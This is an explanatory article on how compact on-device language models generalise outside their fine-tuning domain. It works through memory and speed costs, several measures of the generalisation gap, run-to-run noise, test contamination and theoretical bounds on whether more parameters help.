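# Out-of-domain generalisation in compact language models: does a larger parameter count make them more robust?

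## Compact language models and unfamiliar text

A compact language model is one small enough to run on a phone or an embedded board. The usual measure of its size is the parameter count, the number of values the model learned in training, which ranges from tens of millions to a few billion for compact models. The upper limit is a convention. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers, sets it at 8 billion. Models of every size tend to do worse on text unlike the text they were trained for. Out-of-domain generalisation is how well a model performs on such text, and it is not obvious whether small models generalise worse than large ones.

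Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 3 billion parameters on a few thousand pharmacy questions for a phone app about medicines. The model does well on pharmacy questions that were not in the training set, but it gives a bad answer when a user asks about a landlord who will not return a deposit. A model with 8 billion parameters would also run on some phones, but it would use well over twice the memory and run at less than half the speed. The developer has to decide whether the larger model would have answered the landlord question any better.

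### From pretraining to the app

The model in such an app is trained in two stages. In pretraining, a laboratory runs the model over an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) a little better. The aim is general ability with language. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task or subject, here the pharmacy questions.

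Fine-tuning every parameter produces a complete second copy of the model, which is awkward on a phone. An adapter avoids this. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones beside them. *Orion* (2026), a study of language models on the AI processor in Apple's chips, gives the common form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, as

Y = XW + α(XA)B

where X is the input to a layer, W is the layer's original d × d matrix of weights, and α is a scaling factor. A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d. With d = 2,048 and r = 16, the original matrix holds about 4.2 million weights and the adapter about 66,000. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity to change what the layer does, and costs more memory.

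*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model of roughly 3 billion parameters and a programming framework that let outside developers train LoRA adapters for it. The documentation for Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* toolkit presents adapters as a way to give the model new skills or domains. According to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. A developer who wants a specialised model on a current iPhone now has to supply one, and so has to choose its size.

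The developer could also skip fine-tuning and give the questions directly to the pretrained model. A test with no training examples from the task or domain is zero-shot. If the developer puts a few worked examples before the question, the test is few-shot, and the model receives information about the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that a few examples can convey an output format, a specialist vocabulary or a local rule. Unrepresentative examples can lead the model to a wrong shortcut.

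### What counts as a different domain

A domain is a body of text or tasks with a shared source, subject or style. Pharmacy questions that the developer held back from training are in-domain, and the landlord question is out-of-domain. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" to mean out-of-domain.

*What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) called "domain" an overloaded term with no agreed definition. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) proposed replacing it with "variety", because texts differ along many fuzzy dimensions at once. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) focuses on two of these, topic and genre, because they seem to account for most of the effect on models in practice. For an app that answers questions about medicines, a question about a landlord changes the topic, while a doctor's abbreviated notes about the same medicines change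 the genre. Both are outside the app's domain, but there is no reason to expect the same loss in performance from each.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a typical experiment in *Doge Tickets*. They took 6,000 Amazon reviews from each of seven product categories and trained a model to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. In one split, they trained on beauty, cars, digital music and gift cards, and tested on industrial supplies, films and software. The task was the same for both groups. They used three different splits, which is sensible because some pairs of categories are much more alike than others.

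Sometimes the right answer changes with the domain. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of 449 papers, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The survey distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), does not, from label shift, where p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. If the review text alone does not reveal the product, a larger model has no more information than a small one for choosing the answer. Adding the product's name to the input solves this.

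A change of domain also differs from a change to the surface of an input. If a sum about a pharmacy that starts with 12 boxes and sells 5 is changed to use 31 and 17, the subject, task and method stay the same. A model that solves the first version but fails the second has a problem with arithmetic or with memorised examples, whatever its knowledge of other fields. Typos are a similar case. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that puts one typo into a chosen percentage of the words in simple machine-written stories. A model trained from scratch on the clean stories has seen practically no typos, so the altered stories are out-of-distribution in a strict statistical sense, but they are still the same stories. Good results on typos or altered numbers are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle tenancy law, even where a paper groups surface changes and new domains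 under "robustness".

### Testing without the target, and adapting to it

The developer might respond to the complaint by collecting tenancy questions and training the model on them too. This is domain adaptation, which, as Yang and colleagues stress, differs from out-of-domain testing because training uses examples from the target domain. The examples may come with correct answers (supervised adaptation), without them (unsupervised adaptation), or as a mixture of the two.

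Adapting a model to a new subject is often sensible, but its score afterwards doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones. A score after training on 500 tenancy questions shows how fast the model learns tenancy law, and the app's next user may ask about tax or car repair. Out-of-domain testing is meant for subjects the developer did not foresee, so the training set must contain nothing from the test domain, and strictly the test domain should not guide the choice between versions of the model either. Yang and colleagues followed this only in part. They used examples from the training domains to decide which saved version of each model to test. But they also pruned some models (removed parts of them), and the amount of pruning they report is the one that gave the best out-of-domain results.

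### What the model saw before fine-tuning

Pretraining is the harder complication. The pharmacy questions used for fine-tuning do not cover tenancy law, but a model pretrained on the web has very likely already been trained on text about deposits and landlords.

It is difficult to say how much of it the model has read. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, using small classifiers that imitate the labels of a much larger language model. Health made up 6.5% of the tokens, and crime and law 3.1%, or about 6 billion. Among formats, legal notices such as licences and terms of service made up 0.6%, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs. The scheme puts pages about renting under "home and hobbies", so even with the whole corpus labelled there is no single figure for the landlord question.

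*From Approximation to Emergence* observes that a broad pretraining mixture makes many target domains more familiar to the model, but that it is hard to say which domains an opaque mixture covers. A model can therefore look robust because a benchmark happens to resemble its pretraining data.

Researchers can check only some models for prior exposure to a test text. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) did so for OLMo-2, whose developers publish its full training set, by searching that set for every sentence of the test texts. It used only such open models because it found no reliable detection method that works on all models. Most phone models are released without their training data, so calling a test out-of-domain for them is partly an assumption. The 2022 review of generalisation research classed such cases as "assumed shift". It found that their share was rising as pretraining corpora grew,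 and called this a move in the wrong direction.

Knowing that a test's words occurred in pretraining also tells us little about how well a model will do on it. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports results for a model of 3.36 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens from each of several web corpora. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scored 73.65 after training on a corpus filtered for educational value and 60.77 after training on C4, an older and more general crawl, though both corpora contained at least 99.98% of the benchmark's vocabulary. The parameter count was the same in both cases, so a similar gap between a small model from one company and a large model from another may not be due to size. Wettig and colleagues rebalanced the topics in the training data while keeping the number of tokens the same, which raised a model of about 1.4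 billion parameters from 62.2% to 70.3% on ARC-Easy but lowered its scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points on three tests of common sense.

For a fine-tuned model, "out-of-domain" nearly always means outside the fine-tuning data. For a model tested zero-shot, it means at most that the test text is probably rare in the pretraining data. The term can be used in the stricter sense, outside all of the training data, only for a model trained from scratch on known text, such as the one trained on typo-free stories.

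### What a larger model costs on a phone

If memory and speed were free, the developer would simply take the bigger model. The memory that the weights need follows from

bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.5 GB. At 16 bits it would take 6 GB. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantisation, leaves the parameter count unchanged.

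Phones typically have 6 to 12 GB of memory, according to Miranda and colleagues, but an app gets only part of it. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who works on phone models, estimates that an app can rely on about 2 GB on an 8 GB phone. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* gives a higher limit, often just under 4 GB. A running model also needs memory beyond its weights, and a 3-billion-parameter model used about 2.4 GiB in total on the phone tested in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025). The developer's smaller model is already too big by the engineer's estimate.

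Speed has a ceiling of its own. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read from memory every weight that the model uses. So

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the number of bytes that the memory can deliver each second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply this to a flagship phone with 77 GB/s. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies 4 GB, which caps it at about 19 tokens per second, and a faster processor would not raise the cap.

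Real speeds are lower, since the chip also rereads its stored results for the conversation so far and spends time on attention and scheduling. How much lower depends on the machine. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), one data-centre chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth on this kind of work, while a much faster one reached only 27%. If the model does not fit entirely in memory, the device must read the rest from storage for every token, and *LazyWeights* (2026) shows that this reading then takes up most of the time.

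Both formulas need a parameter count, and for some models there are two. A mixture of experts sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Its total parameters are all those that the device must store, while its active parameters are those used for one token. Memory depends on the first number and speed on the second. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) includes two phone models of this type, with weights in the 8-billion class and around a billion parameters active per token. The arithmetic at 4 bits and 77 GB/s shows the difference:

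| Model | Weights to store | Read per token | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, all active | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 51 tokens/s |
| 8 billion, all active | 4 GB | 4 GB | 19 tokens/s |
| 8 billion, 1 billion active | 4 GB | 0.5 GB | 154 tokens/s |

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports a wider gap between total and active parameters in Apple's 2026 on-device model, which has 20 billion in total and 1 to 4 billion active. Model names can also mislead. *RUBATO* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 4 E4B reads about 4.64 billion parameters per token, despite the "4B" in its name. When someone asks whether a "larger" model is more robust, it matters which count they mean.

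### Two questions about size

The developer's problem involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a larger model scores higher outside its training domain, and whether its score drops less between that domain and others.

The generalisation gap is a model's in-domain score minus its out-of-domain score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 3-billion model gets 80% of pharmacy questions right and 60% of tenancy questions, and the 8-billion model gets 88% and 68%. The larger model is 8 points better on tenancy, but both models have a gap of 20 points. If the larger model had scored 64% on tenancy, it would still be the better choice there, but its gap would be 24 points. Dividing the gap by the in-domain score can change which model looks better.

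A developer choosing a model to answer tenancy questions needs only its score on those questions. The gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar text matters to a developer who has only the pharmacy score and wants to know how far to trust it in other domains. It also matters to one who wants to know whether size makes a model more robust or just better at everything.

There are plausible reasons to expect compact models to have either a smaller or a larger gap. *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models* (Štefánik, 2022) describes the traditional view that a network with less capacity should show a smaller gap, much as a simple curve fitted to noisy points is less wrong between them than a complex one. It also cites experiments in which networks with far more parameters than this theory seems to allow generalised better. But the large studies of generalisation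 measures that it surveys mostly used fairly small image classifiers trained from scratch, and none tested large pretrained language models.

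## How the generalisation gap is measured

Two researchers can test the same pair of models and disagree about which is more robust if they use different formulas for the loss. Suppose the developer's 3-billion model again gets 80% of pharmacy questions and 60% of tenancy questions right, and the 8-billion model now gets 92% and 70%. In the table below, "in" is the in-domain score and "out" is the out-of-domain score.

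| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain score | out | 60 | 70 | Large |
| Absolute gap | in − out | 20 | 22 | Small |
| Relative gap | (in − out) ÷ in | 25% | 23.9% | Large |
| Ratio of error rates | (100 − out) ÷ (100 − in) | 2 | 3.75 | Small |
| Cross-domain transfer ratio | out ÷ in | 0.75 | 0.76 | Large |
| Domain specialisation index | in ÷ average score in other domains | 1.33 | 1.31 | Large |
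| Effective robustness | out − score predicted from in | +1 | −1 | Small |

The last row is calculated using a prediction from a line fitted to the scores of many other models. Here the line is out = in − 21, which predicts an out-of-domain score of 59 for the small model and 71 for the large one.

Several rows contain the same information. With only one outside domain, the transfer ratio is one minus the relative gap, and the specialisation index is one divided by the transfer ratio, so all three always rank models in the same order. In this example, effective robustness is 21 minus the absolute gap because the line has a slope of one. With a different slope, the two measures can rank models differently.

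### Choosing a measure

When only the tenancy score matters, a small labelled sample may be enough to estimate it. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, compared ways to rank models that had performed similarly in training. Accuracy on a few target-domain examples was a surprisingly strong baseline, even against methods that analysed which words the models relied on.

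A developer who has only a pharmacy score can subtract the absolute gap found in earlier tests to estimate the tenancy score. The ratio of error rates is useful for planning support staff. The large model would give wrong answers almost four times as often on tenancy as on pharmacy, so a complaints team sized from the pharmacy test would be far too small. The large model would still make fewer mistakes on tenancy than the small one, 30 per hundred questions against 40.

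The relative gap is the share of performance that a model loses outside its domain, and the transfer ratio is the share it keeps. Both help when comparing apps whose scores start at different levels. The specialisation index summarises how unevenly a model performs across several subjects. Effective robustness is mostly useful to researchers, and can show whether a larger model does better outside its domain than its in-domain score predicts.

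*Fragile Mastery* (Jha and Paudel, 2025) defines the relative gap (which it calls the generalisation gap), the transfer ratio and the specialisation index for on-device models. Its main example is a medical chatbot with 10.5 million parameters on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. The chatbot's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, was 0.95 on medical questions and 0.40 on general ones. This gives a relative gap of 0.55 ÷ 0.95, or 57.9%.

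Jha and Paudel's worked figures are inconsistent. For the specialisation index, they average three outside scores, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and get 0.95 ÷ 0.45 = 2.11. Their summary table lists this average of 0.45 beside a gap of 57.9%, but an average of 0.45 gives a gap of 52.6%. They also say that a finance model that scored 0.90 on finance and 0.60 on law retained 33.33% of its performance, when it lost that share and retained 66.7%. The definitions are still usable, but anyone comparing another model with the chatbot should check which outside score was used for each number. One of their sample out-of-domain questions is about today's weather, which no model of any size can answer from its weights.

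### Effective robustness and the line

To compute effective robustness, a researcher scores a collection of models on both tests, plots the out-of-domain scores against the in-domain scores, and fits a line β. For a model f,

ρ(f) = out(f) − β(in(f))

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They first rescale each accuracy a to log(a ÷ (1 − a)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line. The rescaling stretches the top of the range, so a rise from 50% to 62% becomes a step of 0.49 and a rise from 80% to 92% becomes a step of 1.06.

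The choice of reference models can change which model has the higher effective robustness, even when the models' own scores stay the same. In the invented example, the large model scores 12 points higher inside the domain and 10 points higher outside it, or 0.83 points outside for each point inside. If the reference line is steeper than that, the small model has the higher effective robustness, and if it is flatter, the large one does. With the line out = 0.75 × in + 0.5, the predicted out-of-domain scores are 60.5 for the small model and 69.5 for the large one, so their effective robustness is −0.5 and +0.5 points.

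The idea came from work on images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy were strongly correlated across a wide range of models and types of shift. Models with out-of-domain accuracy well above this trend were rare. Andreassen and colleagues noted that only a handful of 204 image classifiers in an earlier study had any effective robustness.

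They then measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In networks pretrained on large image collections, it rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on both the original and the shifted tests kept improving. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the original test, though some remained on two other test sets. Randomly initialised networks never had a significant amount. Larger networks reached higher peaks. Size could therefore appear to improve robustness if fine-tuning stops early, but have no such effect in a longer run of the same experiment.

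On some standard tests, there is fairly good evidence that language models' in-domain and out-of-domain scores fall on a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned eleven base models, from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on passages from Amazon reviews, Reddit and the New York Times. It also trained them to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on a second dataset for that task. In each case, all the models lay on the same line, despite different pretraining data. If this holds generally, a larger model does better outside its domain only by as much as its in-domain score predicts. The newest of these models date from 2023.

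The same study estimates out-of-domain accuracy without correct answers for the new domain, which would suit a developer with unlabelled tenancy questions. The developer fine-tunes several models and counts how often each pair gives the same answer, first on pharmacy questions and then on tenancy questions. A line fitted to these agreement rates has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line, so the developer can use it to estimate a model's tenancy score from its pharmacy score. On the reading tests, the average error of the estimates was between 1.6% and 6.6% of the true value. The method was unreliable for pretrained models tested zero-shot.

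Later work has found that a positive relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can hide subsets of the data on which it reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, to detect toxic online comments, and tested them on comments about other demographic groups. They then searched the 52,823 out-of-domain comments for such a subset, and found 25,000 on which models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do worse. A search like this is likely to find something, but they measured the correlation on models kept out of the search, and random subsets of the comments still showed the usual positive relation.

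Errors in the training data can also reverse the line. In the image experiments of *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy became negatively correlated when many training labels were wrong and the networks trained long enough to fit them. Stopping earlier kept the correlation positive. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with a strong positive correlation is a poor test of whether models rely on shortcuts, cues that work only in the training domain. If the shift broke the shortcuts, models that gained accuracy from them in-domain would fall behind other models out of domain.

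A model may also fall above the line on one test and below it on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on the sentence-inference task. They scored checkpoints from each run on the training domain and on seven other datasets. For each outside dataset, they predicted the score from the in-domain score and kept the residual, which works like effective robustness within a single run. They then tested whether checkpoints with a high residual on one dataset also had high residuals on the others. Depending on the model, the relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it was no more consistent in larger models. Effective robustness measured on a single outside test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another domain.

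### Ceilings, floors and unequal tests

Comparing gaps assumes that the two tests work like two rulers with the same markings, which they rarely do.

When in-domain scores approach 100%, the ratio of error rates becomes very sensitive to small changes in those scores. If the large model improved from 92% to 96% on pharmacy and stayed at 70% on tenancy, its ratio would double from 3.75 to 7.5, and its relative gap would grow from 23.9% to 27.1%. The model would look less robust on every measure of loss, though no tenancy user would be worse off. If the pharmacy test is too easy, both models score near the top, so the test no longer shows how much better the large one is, and the comparison of gaps depends almost entirely on the tenancy scores.

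A gap can be misleading when a score is close to what guessing would give. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on one inference dataset, it scored 96.1% there, 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third. The third score is no better than guessing, which gives 50% on that test, yet the relative gap is 48%, which suggests that the model kept about half of its ability. A weak model also has fewer points to lose. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded benchmark questions for 23 models and found that the drop in points on a general-knowledge test grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.84. The small models may have dropped less because they started closer to chance, so a drop in points should always be reported with the starting score.

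The outside test may be harder than the in-domain test. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how confusing they were and found that a larger share of confusing images was a major source of the drop in accuracy on out-of-domain sets. The developer can check this by fine-tuning a copy of the large model on tenancy questions. If that copy gets only 75% on the tenancy test, most of the 22-point gap comes from the harder test and about 5 points come from the lack of tenancy training.

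Two other methods make tests more comparable, but each has drawbacks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) pairs each task for an AI agent with an altered version of the same task and computes the percentage loss between them, using the same formula as the relative gap. Models with identical scores on the original tasks lost very different amounts. Pairing controls for difficulty but doesn't test a change of subject, and with only 25 original tasks per benchmark, each task accounts for four percentage points of the score. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tune every model in the same way on a benchmark before testing on it. This makes rankings from different benchmarks agree more closely, but the benchmark is then no longer out-of-domain.

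The gap must also be measured with the same metric for the small and large models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is effectively choosing between, so lower is better. In Jha and Paudel's chatbot, perplexity rose from 15 to 85 outside the medical domain, an increase of 467%, while F1 fell by 57.9%. Both figures describe the same model on the same change of domain, so using one for the small model and the other for the large model would not give a meaningful comparison.

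Perplexity and F1 are not safe substitutes for each other. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two in-domain, so lower perplexity went with better answers, but a positive correlation out-of-domain. The checkpoint with the best out-of-domain accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident and perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily.

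Even plain accuracy can differ between two datasets only because the mix of correct answers differs. A classifier that labels every message "not urgent" scores 90% where nine in ten messages are not urgent and 50% where half are, a 40-point gap with no change in its behaviour. For this reason *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also reports macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class.

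### Variation between training runs

The order of the training examples and some of the starting weights are random, and in-domain scores often don't show how much this matters. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on an inference dataset, changing only these two things. In-domain accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. This was one of the most variable kinds of sentence, and the runs were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories.

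Larger models can be just as erratic with little training data. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 examples and repeated each run three times. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model averaged 81.8% on one outside dataset, with a spread of ±24.8 points. The 13-billion and 30-billion versions of OPT scored 83.9 ± 13.4 and 86.8 ± 14.2 there, a 2.9-point difference that is much smaller than the spread of either result.

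Noise from random seeds varies by task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned large language models with five random seeds each and reported variances from 0.07 on a paraphrase task to 18.22 on a small inference task, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 4.3 points.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how adapter training on health, law or finance changes the scores of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a general test of truthfulness. The standard deviation over three seeds was at most 1.3 points, so Gemma-2 2B's loss of 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on health or finance is clearly more than noise. TinyLlama's loss of 0.4 points after legal training, with a standard deviation of 0.34, could be chance.

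The difference between two models' gaps combines the noise of four scores. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1 point for in-domain scores and 4 points for out-of-domain scores. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 points, for a single model's gap and about 5.8 points for the difference between two models' gaps. Three runs are common, but the table's difference of 2 points would need around 34 runs of each model to be two standard errors from zero.

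Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't capture the variation caused by pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) pretrained BERT repeatedly with different seeds and compared the models' answers after fine-tuning. On most in-domain tests, pairs of models agreed on more than 90% of examples, and using different pretraining seeds lowered agreement by only 1 or 2 points. On an out-of-domain test, it lowered agreement from 88% to 82%. Companies usually release one pretrained model of each size, so a comparison between a 3-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model normally includes only one pretraining run for each.

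### Leaked test items

Test questions can also leak into the pretraining data. Leaked pharmacy questions raise the in-domain score and widen the gap, while leaked tenancy questions narrow it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that contamination inflates accuracy on popular benchmarks by 7% to 14%, even when only the questions leaked. If 7 points of the large model's tenancy score came from leakage, its real score would be 63% and its relative gap would be 31.5%. It would then do worse than the small model on every measure in the table except the out-of-domain score.

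Rewording the questions is an easy check for contamination, since a model that memorised the wording should do worse on a paraphrase. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found few cases of high scores on original questions and low scores on their paraphrases, and concluded that there was little contamination. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased six benchmarks for 34 models and found that scores declined significantly while the ranking stayed fairly stable. The decline could come from memorised wording or from sensitivity to phrasing. Paraphrasing also cannot detect contamination when a model learned the fact itself from a leaked question and answer.

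Li and colleagues avoid leaks of test text into the training data by testing models on text written after that data ends. They collected articles, code and papers from 83 months and compared how well 14 models compressed text from before and after their training cutoffs. A model that predicts text better can compress it into a smaller file. The first LLaMA models, with training data mostly up to 2020, got rapidly worse on later news, while Llama 2 held steady until its cutoff in September 2022. Newer text can still come from the same domain as the training data, such as news, so this measures a change of date more than a change of domain.

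*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces natural language with artificial languages generated by explicit grammar rules. This lets the researchers compute how far apart two languages are, which nobody can do precisely for pharmacy and tenancy questions. They taught a model one language and tested it on five others at increasing distances, and it did well only on the nearest.

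## What theory predicts about model size

The classical theory of learning across domains depends on how far apart the two domains are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a yes/no classifier in a new domain. Suppose the app includes a classifier that marks messages as urgent or not urgent, and the developer trained it on pharmacy messages. Its error on tenancy messages satisfies

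tenancy error ≤ pharmacy error + d/2 + λ + sampling term

Both λ and d depend on the whole set of classifiers that the architecture can represent, one for each setting of its weights.

λ measures whether a single classifier could handle both domains. For each classifier in the set, add its pharmacy error to its tenancy error. The smallest sum is λ. If the same words need different answers in the two domains, as with "it doesn't run" in reviews of software and mascara, λ stays above zero however large the model is.

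d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in the set can differ between domains. It is twice the largest difference for any pair. For example, if one pair disagrees on 5% of pharmacy messages and 35% of tenancy messages, and no pair has a larger difference, d/2 is 0.30. When d is large, two classifiers that almost always agree on pharmacy messages can disagree on many tenancy messages.

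The proof compares the trained classifier with the best shared classifier, which gives λ. The trained classifier's tenancy error is at most the shared classifier's tenancy error plus the rate at which the two disagree on tenancy messages. That rate is at most d/2 higher than the rate at which they disagree on pharmacy messages. They can disagree on a pharmacy message only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their pharmacy errors. Combining these bounds gives the limit.

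A larger architecture that can represent everything a smaller one can, and more, changes the terms in different directions. The numbers here are invented:

| Term | Effect of more capacity | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy error | Can fall | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| d/2 | Cannot fall | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| λ | Can fall, but not rise | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Limit on tenancy error | Either | 0.46 | 0.49 |

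d cannot fall because the larger set still contains every pair of classifiers in the smaller one, and some of the new pairs may disagree more. In this example the larger model has the higher limit, though its actual tenancy error could still be lower.

The sampling term covers the uncertainty from estimating d with a finite number of unlabelled messages. It is

4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m)

where m is the number of messages from each domain and δ is the chance that the limit fails. v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way, and it generally grows with the number of parameters. With v = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a million messages from each domain, the sampling term alone is 0.68. If v were a billion, it would take about 900 billion messages from each domain to bring the term below 1, and a limit of 1 is useless because no error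 rate is higher. The theorem therefore can't tell the developer whether 3 or 8 billion parameters is better, but it does show that extra capacity can help through the pharmacy error and λ and do harm through d.

### Loss that only a larger model can remove

Ben-David and colleagues' limit covers every classifier that an architecture could represent, including ones that training would never produce. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what training on a given mixture of data produces at each size. They began with a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the losses of models of many sizes (mostly general language models, though also search models). A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The usual form is

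loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. L₀ is the loss that no model can remove.

With unlimited training data D, the term B/D^β disappears, but A/N^α remains because it depends on the parameter count N. Huang and colleagues take α to be about 0.46 from earlier work. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters then multiplies A/N^α by (3 ÷ 8)^0.46, or 0.64, so if the term adds 1 unit of loss to the smaller model, it adds 0.64 to the larger one. The smaller model can catch up through more data only if limited data adds more than 0.36 units to the larger model's loss. Otherwise some loss remains that only a larger model can remove.

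Huang and colleagues call this argument phenomenological, since the power law may not hold with unlimited data. The argument also concerns average loss, which doesn't show the kinds of text on which the small model does worse. They studied that question by building an artificial problem in which they could calculate the answer.

### Which features a small model drops

In the artificial problem, a model receives a list of 1,024 random numbers and has to compute certain combinations of them, called features. The features depend on the task, and most experiments use 32 tasks with no features in common. The model first compresses the list into N numbers, where N is the model's width. All the tasks share these N numbers, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer from them.

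Each feature has a strength, the amount of its task's loss that disappears when the model captures it. Huang and colleagues define a feature's utility as

utility = task frequency × feature strength

and prove that the lowest total loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility. Capturing a feature lowers the loss only on examples of its own task, so a strong feature of a very rare task can be worth less than a weak feature of a common one. Every task is easy enough for a small model to learn by itself, and a small model fails on some of them only because it has to learn them all together.

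The measured losses matched this prediction. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, and extending some to a million did not improve performance on the tasks that a narrow model had dropped. Task frequency alone did not always predict the order of learning. If a common task spread its signal over many weak features, a model could learn some of them later than the strong features of a rarer task.

Huang and colleagues also studied how a small model loses a rare task during training. Each training step shifts the shared weights to reduce the loss on the current examples, so steps on common tasks can undo an earlier step on a rare one. They proved a bound on the pull of the common tasks:

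pull of common tasks ≤ 2 √(u₁ × R)

Here u₁ is the highest utility of any common feature, and R is the total utility of the common features the model has not yet captured. A wide model can capture nearly all the common features, so R is close to zero and the pull is weak.

For a model with a single hidden unit trained on two tasks, about e^(−2ηG) of the progress on the rare task remains after G steps on the common one, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, 82% remains after 10 steps and 14% after 100. To test this in larger models, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch, which kept the rare task's total frequency the same. Narrow models improved after each batch but lost the gain before the next one, while wide models kept most of the gain and improved further with each batch.

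### The critical width, worked by hand

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and its jth feature has strength 1/j². A rare task makes up the other 1% and has one feature of strength 1.

The rare feature's utility is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The utility of common feature j is 0.99/j², which is 0.0122 for the ninth feature and 0.0099 for the tenth. Nine common features therefore rank above the rare one, and a model needs a width of 10 to learn it. The same calculation for rarer tasks gives:

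| Frequency of rare task | Common features with higher utility | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 100 |

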